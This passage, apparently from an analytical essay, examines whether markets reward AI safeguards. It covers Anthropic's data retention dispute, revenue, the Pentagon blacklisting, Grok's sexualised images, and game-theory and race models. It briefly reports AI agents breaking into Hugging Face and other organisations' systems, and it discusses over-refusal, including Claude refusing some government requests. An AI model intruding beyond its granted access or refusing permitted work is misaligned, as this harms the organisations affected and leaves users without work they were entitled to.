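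Public accounts of purchases seldom mention misuse. Dubach reports that Anthropic won contracts in regulated industries after buyers compared it with its competitors, and he names Pfizer, United Airlines and Novo Nordisk among its customers. The only result he describes is from the insurer AIG, which reported that Claude made its underwriting eight to ten times faster in an 18-month pilot. An insurer presumably also checks a supplier's security, but minimum requirements that several suppliers can meet do not give any of them an advantage over the others.

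### The dispute over stored conversations

Customers reacted most visibly to a safeguard in June 2026, when Anthropic began storing their conversations with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days. Most regulated companies wanted zero data retention, under which the developer discards prompts and answers after analysing them, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

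Anthropic predicted that its data retention rule would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" and could harm its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". Customers complained, according to Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, and OpenAI offers eligible customers zero retention even on its most advanced models. A bank could therefore buy a leading model from OpenAI without accepting Anthropic's rule.

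On 1 September, less than three months after introducing the rule, Anthropic announced a replacement called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The company had developed it with more than 100 customers in fields such as finance, healthcare and law, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention until the new system was ready. Anthropic began releasing an early version of the system on 23 November.

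Under the new system, a customer must still keep its prompts and answers for 30 days, but in its own cloud storage and under its own encryption keys. The cloud company runs Anthropic's software, which occasionally scans the stored data for signs of a sophisticated attack. If the software finds any, the customer receives details of the conversation and decides what to do. Anthropic also receives an alert but cannot read the conversation.

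This should work well when a thief is using a customer's stolen key, because the customer also wants to stop the thief. It works less well when the customer is the attacker, because then only the attacker can read the evidence. The system also gives honest customers more work. Help Net Security points out that a regulated company's security team now has to handle the alerts itself.

The episode supports part of Dempsey's argument, because customers resisted a safeguard and a competitor's more attractive terms made their resistance harder to ignore. But they objected to Anthropic holding their data, and many helped design monitoring they could accept. A developer that can detect misuse without reading customers' conversations may therefore attract customers, though mainly because they value the privacy.

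### What revenue can and cannot show

Anthropic's annual run rate, which projects its current revenue over a full year, rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $65 billion by the end of July 2026. Reuters attributed the later figure to an unnamed source, but the company's accounts support it. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026), equivalent to about $68 billion a year. Revenue for the first nine months was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier (Moran, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, 2026).

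These figures rule out the most extreme version of the burden claim, that a company with strong safeguards cannot sell its models, but they do not show that the safeguards helped. The Tech Portal's figures imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.5 billion in the second, so revenue grew by about 143% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. Anthropic introduced its strongest safeguards in June, near the end of the quarter with the fastest growth. From the timing alone, someone might conclude that safeguards had slowed the company's growth.

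Mowshowitz attributes the slower growth partly to the data retention rule, but also to users' dislike of several Opus models and to a strong competing model, OpenAI's Astra. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer. Nobody has published an estimate of how much each factor mattered.

Greater use of Claude by existing customers appears to be a major cause of Anthropic's revenue growth. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%. For every $100 its customers had spent a year earlier, the same group now spent about $900, including those who spent less or left. These customers had already chosen Anthropic, so the increase probably came mostly from giving Claude more work, such as programming. Safeguards may have made some of them more willing to do so, but the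 figure doesn't measure that.

Sales also depend on how Claude reaches customers. Anthropic told investors that individual Claude users often persuade their employers to adopt it, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. Two business customers, thought to be SpaceX and Microsoft, bring in about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, so a change of plan at either company could affect sales more than a better classifier would. Anthropic also depends on cloud companies that sell competing models. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports Anthropic's warning that these companies could favour their own models in pricing and placement.

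Total sales cannot show whether customers reward safeguards. Suppose a developer has better safeguards than its competitor and a model that is better at programming, and sells $50 million of it. If the same model with weaker safeguards would have sold $40 million, the safeguards added $10 million. If it would have sold $55 million, they reduced sales by $5 million. Sales are $50 million in both cases. A lower price or a better deal with a cloud company would make the effect of the safeguards even harder to isolate.

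A change to the safeguards of an existing model would be more informative. Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's block on biology requests in August, so it could reasonably estimate what over-refusal had cost it by comparing biology firms' spending before and after the change, using its other customers' spending to adjust for general growth. The value of robustness would be harder to measure, because customers rarely notice when a model becomes more difficult to jailbreak.

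### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

The Defense Department objected to Anthropic's use restrictions, which are rules on what an authorised customer may do with a model. These restrictions are separate from a model's robustness to jailbreaks and other misuse, and a developer can have either without the other. For example, it could let the military use a model without restriction while making it very hard for outsiders to misuse.

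In February 2026, Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then stopped using Claude and designated the company a supply-chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow*. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement allowed a wide range of military uses.

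Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's action in March and largely ruled for the company in August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. But on 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one.

The courts were applying different laws. The law in the California case defines a supply-chain risk mainly as sabotage by an adversary, according to PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a conservative commentary. The law in the Washington case covers anyone who could deny, disrupt or manipulate the technology's operation. The majority in Washington accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the question depended "on what Anthropic does, not why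 Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the department considered authorised.

Over-refusal seems to have contributed to that fear. PJ Media reports that, according to the court record, Claude had refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. Anthropic had built a separate version, Claude Gov, to handle more national security work, but had kept the two restrictions in it. Like the businesses Amodei describes, the department wanted a model it could control, and it regarded the developer's own limits as a loss of that control.

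The ruling lets the department keep Claude out of its systems and stop contractors from using it on department work. It does not cover the rest of the federal government, some of which regained access to Mythos 5 in June. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by late October Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company had warned investors that the dispute could damage its reputation and lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

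Anthropic kept its restrictions and lost its defence business, but its commercial sales continued to grow. Claude also went to the top of Apple's App Store download chart in the days after the refusal. Some people probably downloaded it to support Anthropic, while others may have been curious after seeing it in the news. A free download is weak evidence that someone will pay, and any approval was for a political position, not for resistance to jailbreaks.

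### Grok's sexualised images

xAI, the developer of Grok, got into trouble for having too few safeguards. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X had Grok alter photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to produce sexualised images. Many of them needed no jailbreak, because Grok simply did what they asked. The problem was therefore a missing safeguard more than one that attackers had managed to defeat.

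In January, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and the British media regulator Ofcom and the European Commission opened formal investigations into X. The company first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, then announced measures to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Most of the visible pressure came from governments rather than business customers cancelling contracts.

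xAI kept important customers and its access to money. That same month, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that his department would bring Grok into its networks. SpaceX acquired xAI in February and went public in June, raising $85.7 billion in total, according to Moran. SpaceX's rockets and satellites also attracted investors, so the sum does not measure confidence in Grok. But the scandal evidently did not prevent Grok's owner from raising a record amount.

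The Defense Department adopted Grok during an international scandal over the model's lack of safeguards, and a few weeks later blacklisted Anthropic for keeping restrictions. But the department is an unusual customer, and its choices are a poor guide to those of a hospital or a bank. The scandal seems to have had little effect on Grok's other safeguards, since Grok 4.5 was still the cheapest to jailbreak of the four models in FAR.AI's July tests.

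### When buyers cannot see quality

Customers might value robustness and still not pay for it if they cannot tell which models have it. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), using the example of used cars. Sellers know whether their cars are sound but buyers do not, so buyers offer a price that reflects the average car. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, so some of them withdraw from the market. Average quality then falls, and so does the price buyers will offer.

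Safeguards could lose a seller money if buyers cannot tell which models have them. Suppose buyers would pay $5 extra for a model they knew had good safeguards, and the safeguards cost the seller $3 per sale. If buyers know only that half of sellers have them, they will pay every seller $2.50 extra. A seller with safeguards then loses 50 cents on each sale, while one without them gains $2.50.

| Share of sellers with safeguards | Extra price paid to every seller | Result for a protected seller | Result for an unprotected seller |
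|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | $3.75 | gains $0.75 | gains $3.75 |
| 50% | $2.50 | loses $0.50 | gains $2.50 |
| 25% | $1.25 | loses $1.75 | gains $1.25 |
| 0% | $0 | would lose $3.00 | gains nothing |

A seller without safeguards earns $3 more than one with them, whatever share of sellers have safeguards. This gives sellers a reason to drop their safeguards, and each one that does lowers the price for the rest. Eventually no seller offers safeguards, even though they cost $3 and buyers would have paid $5 for them.

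A test can solve the problem if it is accurate enough. Suppose that half of the sellers are protected and a test classifies each seller correctly 80% of the time. Buyers would pay $4 extra to a seller that passes and $1 extra to one that fails. On average, a protected seller would receive $1.80 more than an unprotected one ($3.40 versus $1.60), which is less than the $3 cost of safeguards. If the test were right 95% of the time, the difference would be $4.05, which is more than the cost. Public rankings such as FAR.AI's may therefore help only if buyers can rely on them.

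The market for AI models differs from the example in some ways. Akerlof noted that brand names and guarantees can partly make up for buyers' inability to see quality, and Anthropic's reputation for safety may work like a brand name. Good classifiers now cost little to run, so safeguards may cost less relative to what buyers would pay than they do in the example. But safeguards can also make a model refuse harmless requests, which customers notice immediately, unlike robustness. A buyer who sees the blocked requests but not the failed attacks may conclude that the less guarded product is better.

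### When the harm falls on someone else

Even a perfect test of safeguards would not make buyers pay for protection that mainly benefits other people. If a criminal uses Claude to attack a hospital, the attack harms the hospital, not a bank that also uses Claude. Better safeguards might be worth 50 cents to the bank, because they reduce misuse by its own staff, and $10 to potential victims. If they cost $3, they would be worth the cost to society, but the bank would not pay for them. This may be one reason businesses ask more about data protection and reliability, which affect them directly, than about jailbreaks.

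Legal liability could change that by making developers or their customers pay for the harm. Insurers could then charge less for a model that is harder to misuse, as they might for a building with sprinklers. Dempsey's proposal to build safety into the rules on liability relies on this kind of incentive.

So far, the public documents contain more evidence of concern about liability than of customers rewarding safeguards. Moran reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warned investors that people could sue it over harm caused by its models. Neither the lawsuit nor the warning shows that better safeguards would reduce what a developer has to pay.

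Insurers may not cover the largest risks, in which case they could not offer lower premiums for safeguards against them. Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning that losses from a catastrophic incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate". Insurers might still offer lower premiums for smaller and more common losses, such as a company's costs after an employee misuses a model. To set those premiums, an insurer would need to know how much a particular safeguard reduces claims, but it would have the same difficulty as buyers in judging how robust a model is.

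## Competition between developers, and common rules

If customers pay little for protection that mainly helps other people, a company's choice of safeguards depends largely on what its rivals do. Researchers have modeled that choice. Their models leave out most of the real market, but they show when a company loses by being careful and what would change that.

### A market with two companies

Suppose two companies sell similar AI models. Each earns 10 if both use strong safeguards and 8 if neither does, perhaps because frequent misuse puts customers off the whole industry. If only one company skips the safeguards, its model comes out sooner and refuses fewer requests, so it earns 13 and its rival earns 6.

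| One company's earnings | Rival uses safeguards | Rival skips safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| It uses safeguards | 10 | 6 |
| It skips safeguards | 13 | 8 |

Skipping raises the company's earnings from 10 to 13 if its rival is careful, and from 6 to 8 if its rival is careless. Each company earns more by skipping whatever the other does, so both skip and earn 8, although they would each earn 10 if neither skipped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

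A penalty can reverse the result. If a regulator has a 10% chance of catching a company without safeguards and fines it 40 when caught, the expected penalty is 4. Skipping safeguards then earns 9 against a careful rival, where using them earns 10, and 4 against a careless rival, where using them earns 6. Any expected penalty above 3 makes safeguards the better choice in both cases.

The incentive weakens if the penalty also falls on companies with good safeguards. Skilled testers can jailbreak even well-defended models, so if a regulator punished every developer whose model had been jailbroken, a careful company might face an expected penalty of 2, while a careless one would still face 4. Against a careful rival, a company would then earn 8 with safeguards and 9 without them, so skipping them would again be more profitable. To preserve the incentive, the regulator would have to keep the careful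 company's expected penalty below 1, which it could do by punishing only low robustness or severe jailbreaks. The suspension of Fable 5 weakened the incentive, because Fable 5 was one of the best-protected models on sale.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield discuss the same kind of problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They assume that companies would gain if all of them developed AI responsibly, but that competition tempts each one to take less care. They name five factors that make cooperation more likely, four of which correspond to numbers in the table. "Shared upside" is a large benefit when everyone is careful (the 10), and "shared downside" is a large loss when nobody is (the 8). "Low exposure" means that a careful company loses little when another is careless (the 6), and "low advantage" means that the careless company gains little (the 13). The fifth,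 "high trust", is confidence that the others will be careful too.

Trust alone would not help in the original example, because a company earns more by skipping safeguards even if its rival is certain to use them. Trust matters once the advantage of skipping is smaller. If the payoff for skipping while the rival uses safeguards fell from 13 to 9, each company would do best by copying the other. If the rival uses safeguards with probability p, a company would earn 6 + 4p on average by using them and 8 + p by skipping them, so using them would earn more if p were above two-thirds.

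*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* also argues that some of the conflict comes from mistaken beliefs, including too much attention to relative gains. A company that cares only about beating its rival does not care whether both companies earn 10 or both earn 8, so it has no reason to cooperate.

Real companies release new models every few months, which gives them another reason to keep safeguards. In the original example, a company that skips safeguards gains 3 immediately. If its rival responds by skipping them at every later release, the company loses 2 each time and is worse off overall by the second of those releases. This deterrent works only if the rival can see what the company did and the company expects the competition to continue.

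### When one winner takes everything

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. The race ends with the first release. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

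A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each other team, where e is the "enmity" between teams. If e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of n teams cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of watching a rival win is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut has added ε to the risk of disaster. The expected cost is therefore ε/n. Teams stop cutting where the gain equals the cost:

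s = μ/(en)

If the formula gives 1 or more, every team takes full precautions. Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set at 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
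| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity make disaster more likely in the model, although Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams can reduce the risk when μ is high and each team knows only its own capability. They were more surprised that the danger increases when teams know about capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has reason to take risks, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close behind. When all capabilities are known, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity e, up to a maximum of 1.

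This is not an argument against public safeguard rankings such as FAR.AI's, because the dangerous information in the model is about capability, which companies already advertise through benchmark scores. The model also assumes that no buyer cares about precautions, so it cannot show what happens when buyers learn which companies take them.

The market for AI models also differs from the race in that several companies sell capable models at once, and most jailbreaks fall far short of a disaster for everyone. The most useful part of the race model is probably μ, which measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. When μ is high, a team gains little by skimping on safety, and the risk falls. Classifiers are now cheap to run, so a rival would save little by going without them, but waiting for a precise biology classifier would have delayed Fable 5's launch. The race model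 therefore suggests that competition threatens safeguards that delay a launch much more than those that are cheap to run.

### What companies promise to do about rivals

OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies both include provisions about rivals. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires strong safeguards before the company releases a model with capabilities that could cause severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that if a rival "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements".

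OpenAI's reason resembles the argument that attackers will switch models. A rival's poorly guarded release could raise the risk to the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. Under its own conditions, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. "In order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety", it must also stay more protective than the rival and share information to support its claim that it is.

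Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared. The clause is weak because its last condition ties OpenAI's minimum safeguards to the rival's level. On a hypothetical scale from 0 to 100, OpenAI could drop from 80 to 21 and still be more protective than a rival at 20. The condition about overall risk might rule out such a large cut, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met. In the two-company example, the clause would let a careful company earn more than 6 beside a careless one by weakening its safeguards.

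OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In September, OpenAI still applied the framework to Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, and tightened its safeguards even though models with weaker safeguards were on sale. This is only a weak test of the clause, because the clause applies when a rival's model has similarly dangerous capabilities, and few models were as capable as Astra.

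In February 2026, Anthropic narrowed its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The revised policy, quoted by Axios, commits the company to delay as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The wording implies that a company without a lead would achieve little by stopping, because less careful rivals would carry on. Amodei (2026) gives a broader justification in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

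Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, told Axios that all the developers "succumb to the incentives". He blames the companies for the race itself, because they did not push to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

OpenAI's clause depends on how well a rival guards its model, while Anthropic's depends on how close a rival's model is to its own. Anthropic's rule closely resembles how the leader behaves in Armstrong and colleagues' model, reducing its precautions as its lead shrinks.

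Anthropic's actions in November 2026 fit that pattern. It delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company paused the general release of new frontier models, and that Amodei called the delays costly.

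A company that cared only about immediate earnings would have been very unlikely to do this, so the two-company example is too pessimistic about at least some decisions. But Anthropic was probably ahead at the time, and its policy calls for delay when it is ahead. Its conduct in November is therefore poor evidence of what it would do if it were behind.

### Whether good practices spread

Amodei argues that competition can also improve safety, and calls this the "Race to the Top". A careful company publishes its methods, shows that responsible practices are feasible, and benefits from them, so others follow. His main example is recruitment. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says once a few have done so, those companies almost always become "much more interested" in the practice. He says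 customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, but he gives no figures for any of these claims.

In the two-company example, a careful company that attracted better staff would earn more than 6 beside a careless rival, and the careless one would earn less than 13. A large enough total effect would work like a penalty. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts how well recruitment measures this effect. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite a practice because they expect the company to like it, and the rival then overestimates how much the practice matters. His larger objection is that Anthropic has to build leading models to have the most influence, which pushes others to develop more powerful AI faster. Amodei concedes this tension but says the method also works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead.

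If the argument is right, rivals will copy good practices. Several cases allow a rough test of this, and the clearest is OpenAI's framework. OpenAI says in one footnote that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's policy, and in another that Meta's framework informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track. So companies do borrow from each other, in this case a form of internal review that customers hardly notice.

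In other cases, copying is less certain. Google DeepMind also has a policy on severe risks, and *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) introduced its third version. But companies facing the same risks may arrive at similar policies independently. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* describes this as an echo of Anthropic's written constitution for Claude. But OpenAI also had its own reason to revise the document, because it was under scrutiny after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

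OpenAI did not match Anthropic's unpopular data retention rule, which Anthropic soon replaced. Rivals seem more willing to copy a practice that has few drawbacks for them than one their customers dislike.

The most closely watched case began in September 2026, when Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with about the same access as an employee. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the same pledge on 12 September. His quick response looks like an example of the Race to the Top, though both companies were already under pressure over models that had broken into other organisations' systems.

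Anthropic then named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, and Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer they assess, a standard Accenture does not meet.

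METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, is a more independent choice. Anthropic gave it employee-level access in October, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted there, welcomed the step but said "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents.

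OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers these organisations good choices, but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a later and weaker commitment, the White House accord, without mentioning Altman's pledge.

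In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report carried in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputed their account, but whoever is right, staff who fear dismissal will tell evaluators less.

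By the end of November, Anthropic had begun to carry out its pledge, and OpenAI had begun a narrower version. Neither had yet shown that an evaluator's findings would change a decision. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published before its agreement with OpenAI, warned that such work "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence. Apollo's proposal concentrates on models that secretly work against their developers, so an evaluator could follow it well and still report little about how much effort it takes to jailbreak a model.

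If the Race to the Top works, it weakens the case that safeguards give a developer a lasting competitive advantage. The company that introduces a practice wants its rivals to copy it, and once they have, buyers no longer have a reason to prefer that company for that practice.

### What a binding minimum would change

A law can produce the same result without rivals having to be persuaded. In the two-company example, a large enough penalty for skipping safeguards leads both companies to use them, and both earn 10. Safeguards are then a requirement for selling a model, so they give neither company an advantage, just as few people choose a new car for its seat belts when every new car must have them.

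Developers could still compete on how they meet the requirement. If all of them had to reach the same level of robustness, precision might become what sets them apart, because a product that refused fewer harmless requests would be more useful.

A developer that already met a legal minimum for safeguards would have little to do, while a smaller rival would have to pay for red-teaming and expert staff out of lower revenue. Established companies may therefore support rules that also protect their position. The rules would apply only to developers within their jurisdiction, so attackers could still use a capable model developed elsewhere.

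Existing rules mostly specify what developers must do rather than how robust their safeguards must be. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. It sets no minimum cost for a jailbreak and no maximum attack success rate. The maximum fine for these developers is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In the example, skipping safeguards raises a company's revenue by 30%, so a 3% fine would not deter it. The European Commission can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal, which is a much stronger threat.

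OpenAI's response suggests that the legal minimum does not demand much of a leading developer. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices match the EU's code of practice and a California transparency law. It said that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation and included practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". A rule that leading companies already exceed mainly affects the companies behind them, and it will prevent a race to the bottom only if the minimum is high enough.

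The White House accord that leading American developers signed in September 2026 is voluntary. It encourages each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". Because it has no penalty, it does not change the numbers in the two-company example. It might still increase trust if the auditors publish enough for each company to see what the others are doing. But in that example, trust was not enough while skipping safeguards remained so profitable.

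Amodei has proposed a stronger law that would require companies to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the model. Mathur reports that regulators could block a release, or even internal training, if they found the risks unacceptable. The proposal would also require embedded evaluators and limit how quickly AI systems could improve their successors. A power to block releases would make adequate safeguards a condition of sale. The effect on safety would depend on how testers defined "adequate", since a rule that required models to be impossible to jailbreak would probably forbid every model. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard is one possible definition for common attacks.

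### How far rivals may cooperate

Without such a law, companies could try to agree on a minimum standard among themselves. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as illegal regardless of their effects. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. Felstead (2026) argues in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that uncertainty about these rules discourages developers from working together on safety, even where a court would probably allow it.

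The antitrust risk depends on what developers agree to do. Testing each other's models, sharing incidents and writing technical standards leave each company free to decide what to sell. The Frontier Model Forum's scale for rating jailbreaks is one example. A joint promise to pause development when a model proves dangerous is much harder to defend, because it limits output, which is a classic way for competitors to harm customers. Felstead thinks such a pause might nevertheless be the most useful safety measure available.

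He finds a possible example in OpenAI's charter. The company promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. If OpenAI alone decided to stop competing, that would not be an agreement, but assisting a rival presumably requires the rival's consent. The conditions are so vague that the promise may never take effect.

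In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only models they had already released. Felstead suggests that they may have excluded unreleased models because they feared regulators. Commercial secrecy is at least as plausible a reason, since both companies would be reluctant to show an unreleased model to their closest competitor, even if the law allowed it.

Felstead proposes two changes to antitrust law that could reduce the uncertainty. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already requires courts to judge qualifying joint research by the rule of reason, and it limits damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. But it does not cover agreements that restrict output, so his first proposal is a narrow, temporary exception for pauses tied to specific dangers. He also suggests an exemption modelled on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act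 of 2015, which lets companies share information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. This would suit newly discovered jailbreaks, when a delay of a few days can matter.

The government could act sooner without Congress. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their joint guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and could issue new ones that cover safety research. Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan in advance.

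There is good reason to be suspicious of such agreements. A few large companies that agreed to release models more slowly could reduce real dangers, but they could also protect their profits and keep out newcomers in the name of safety. In the two-company example, an agreement to use safeguards raises each company's earnings from 8 to 10, but the table does not show whether customers gain or lose. Felstead therefore wants any exception for pauses to be transparent, time-limited and open to review. A minimum set by law avoids much of this difficulty because each company can comply without making an agreement with its rivals.
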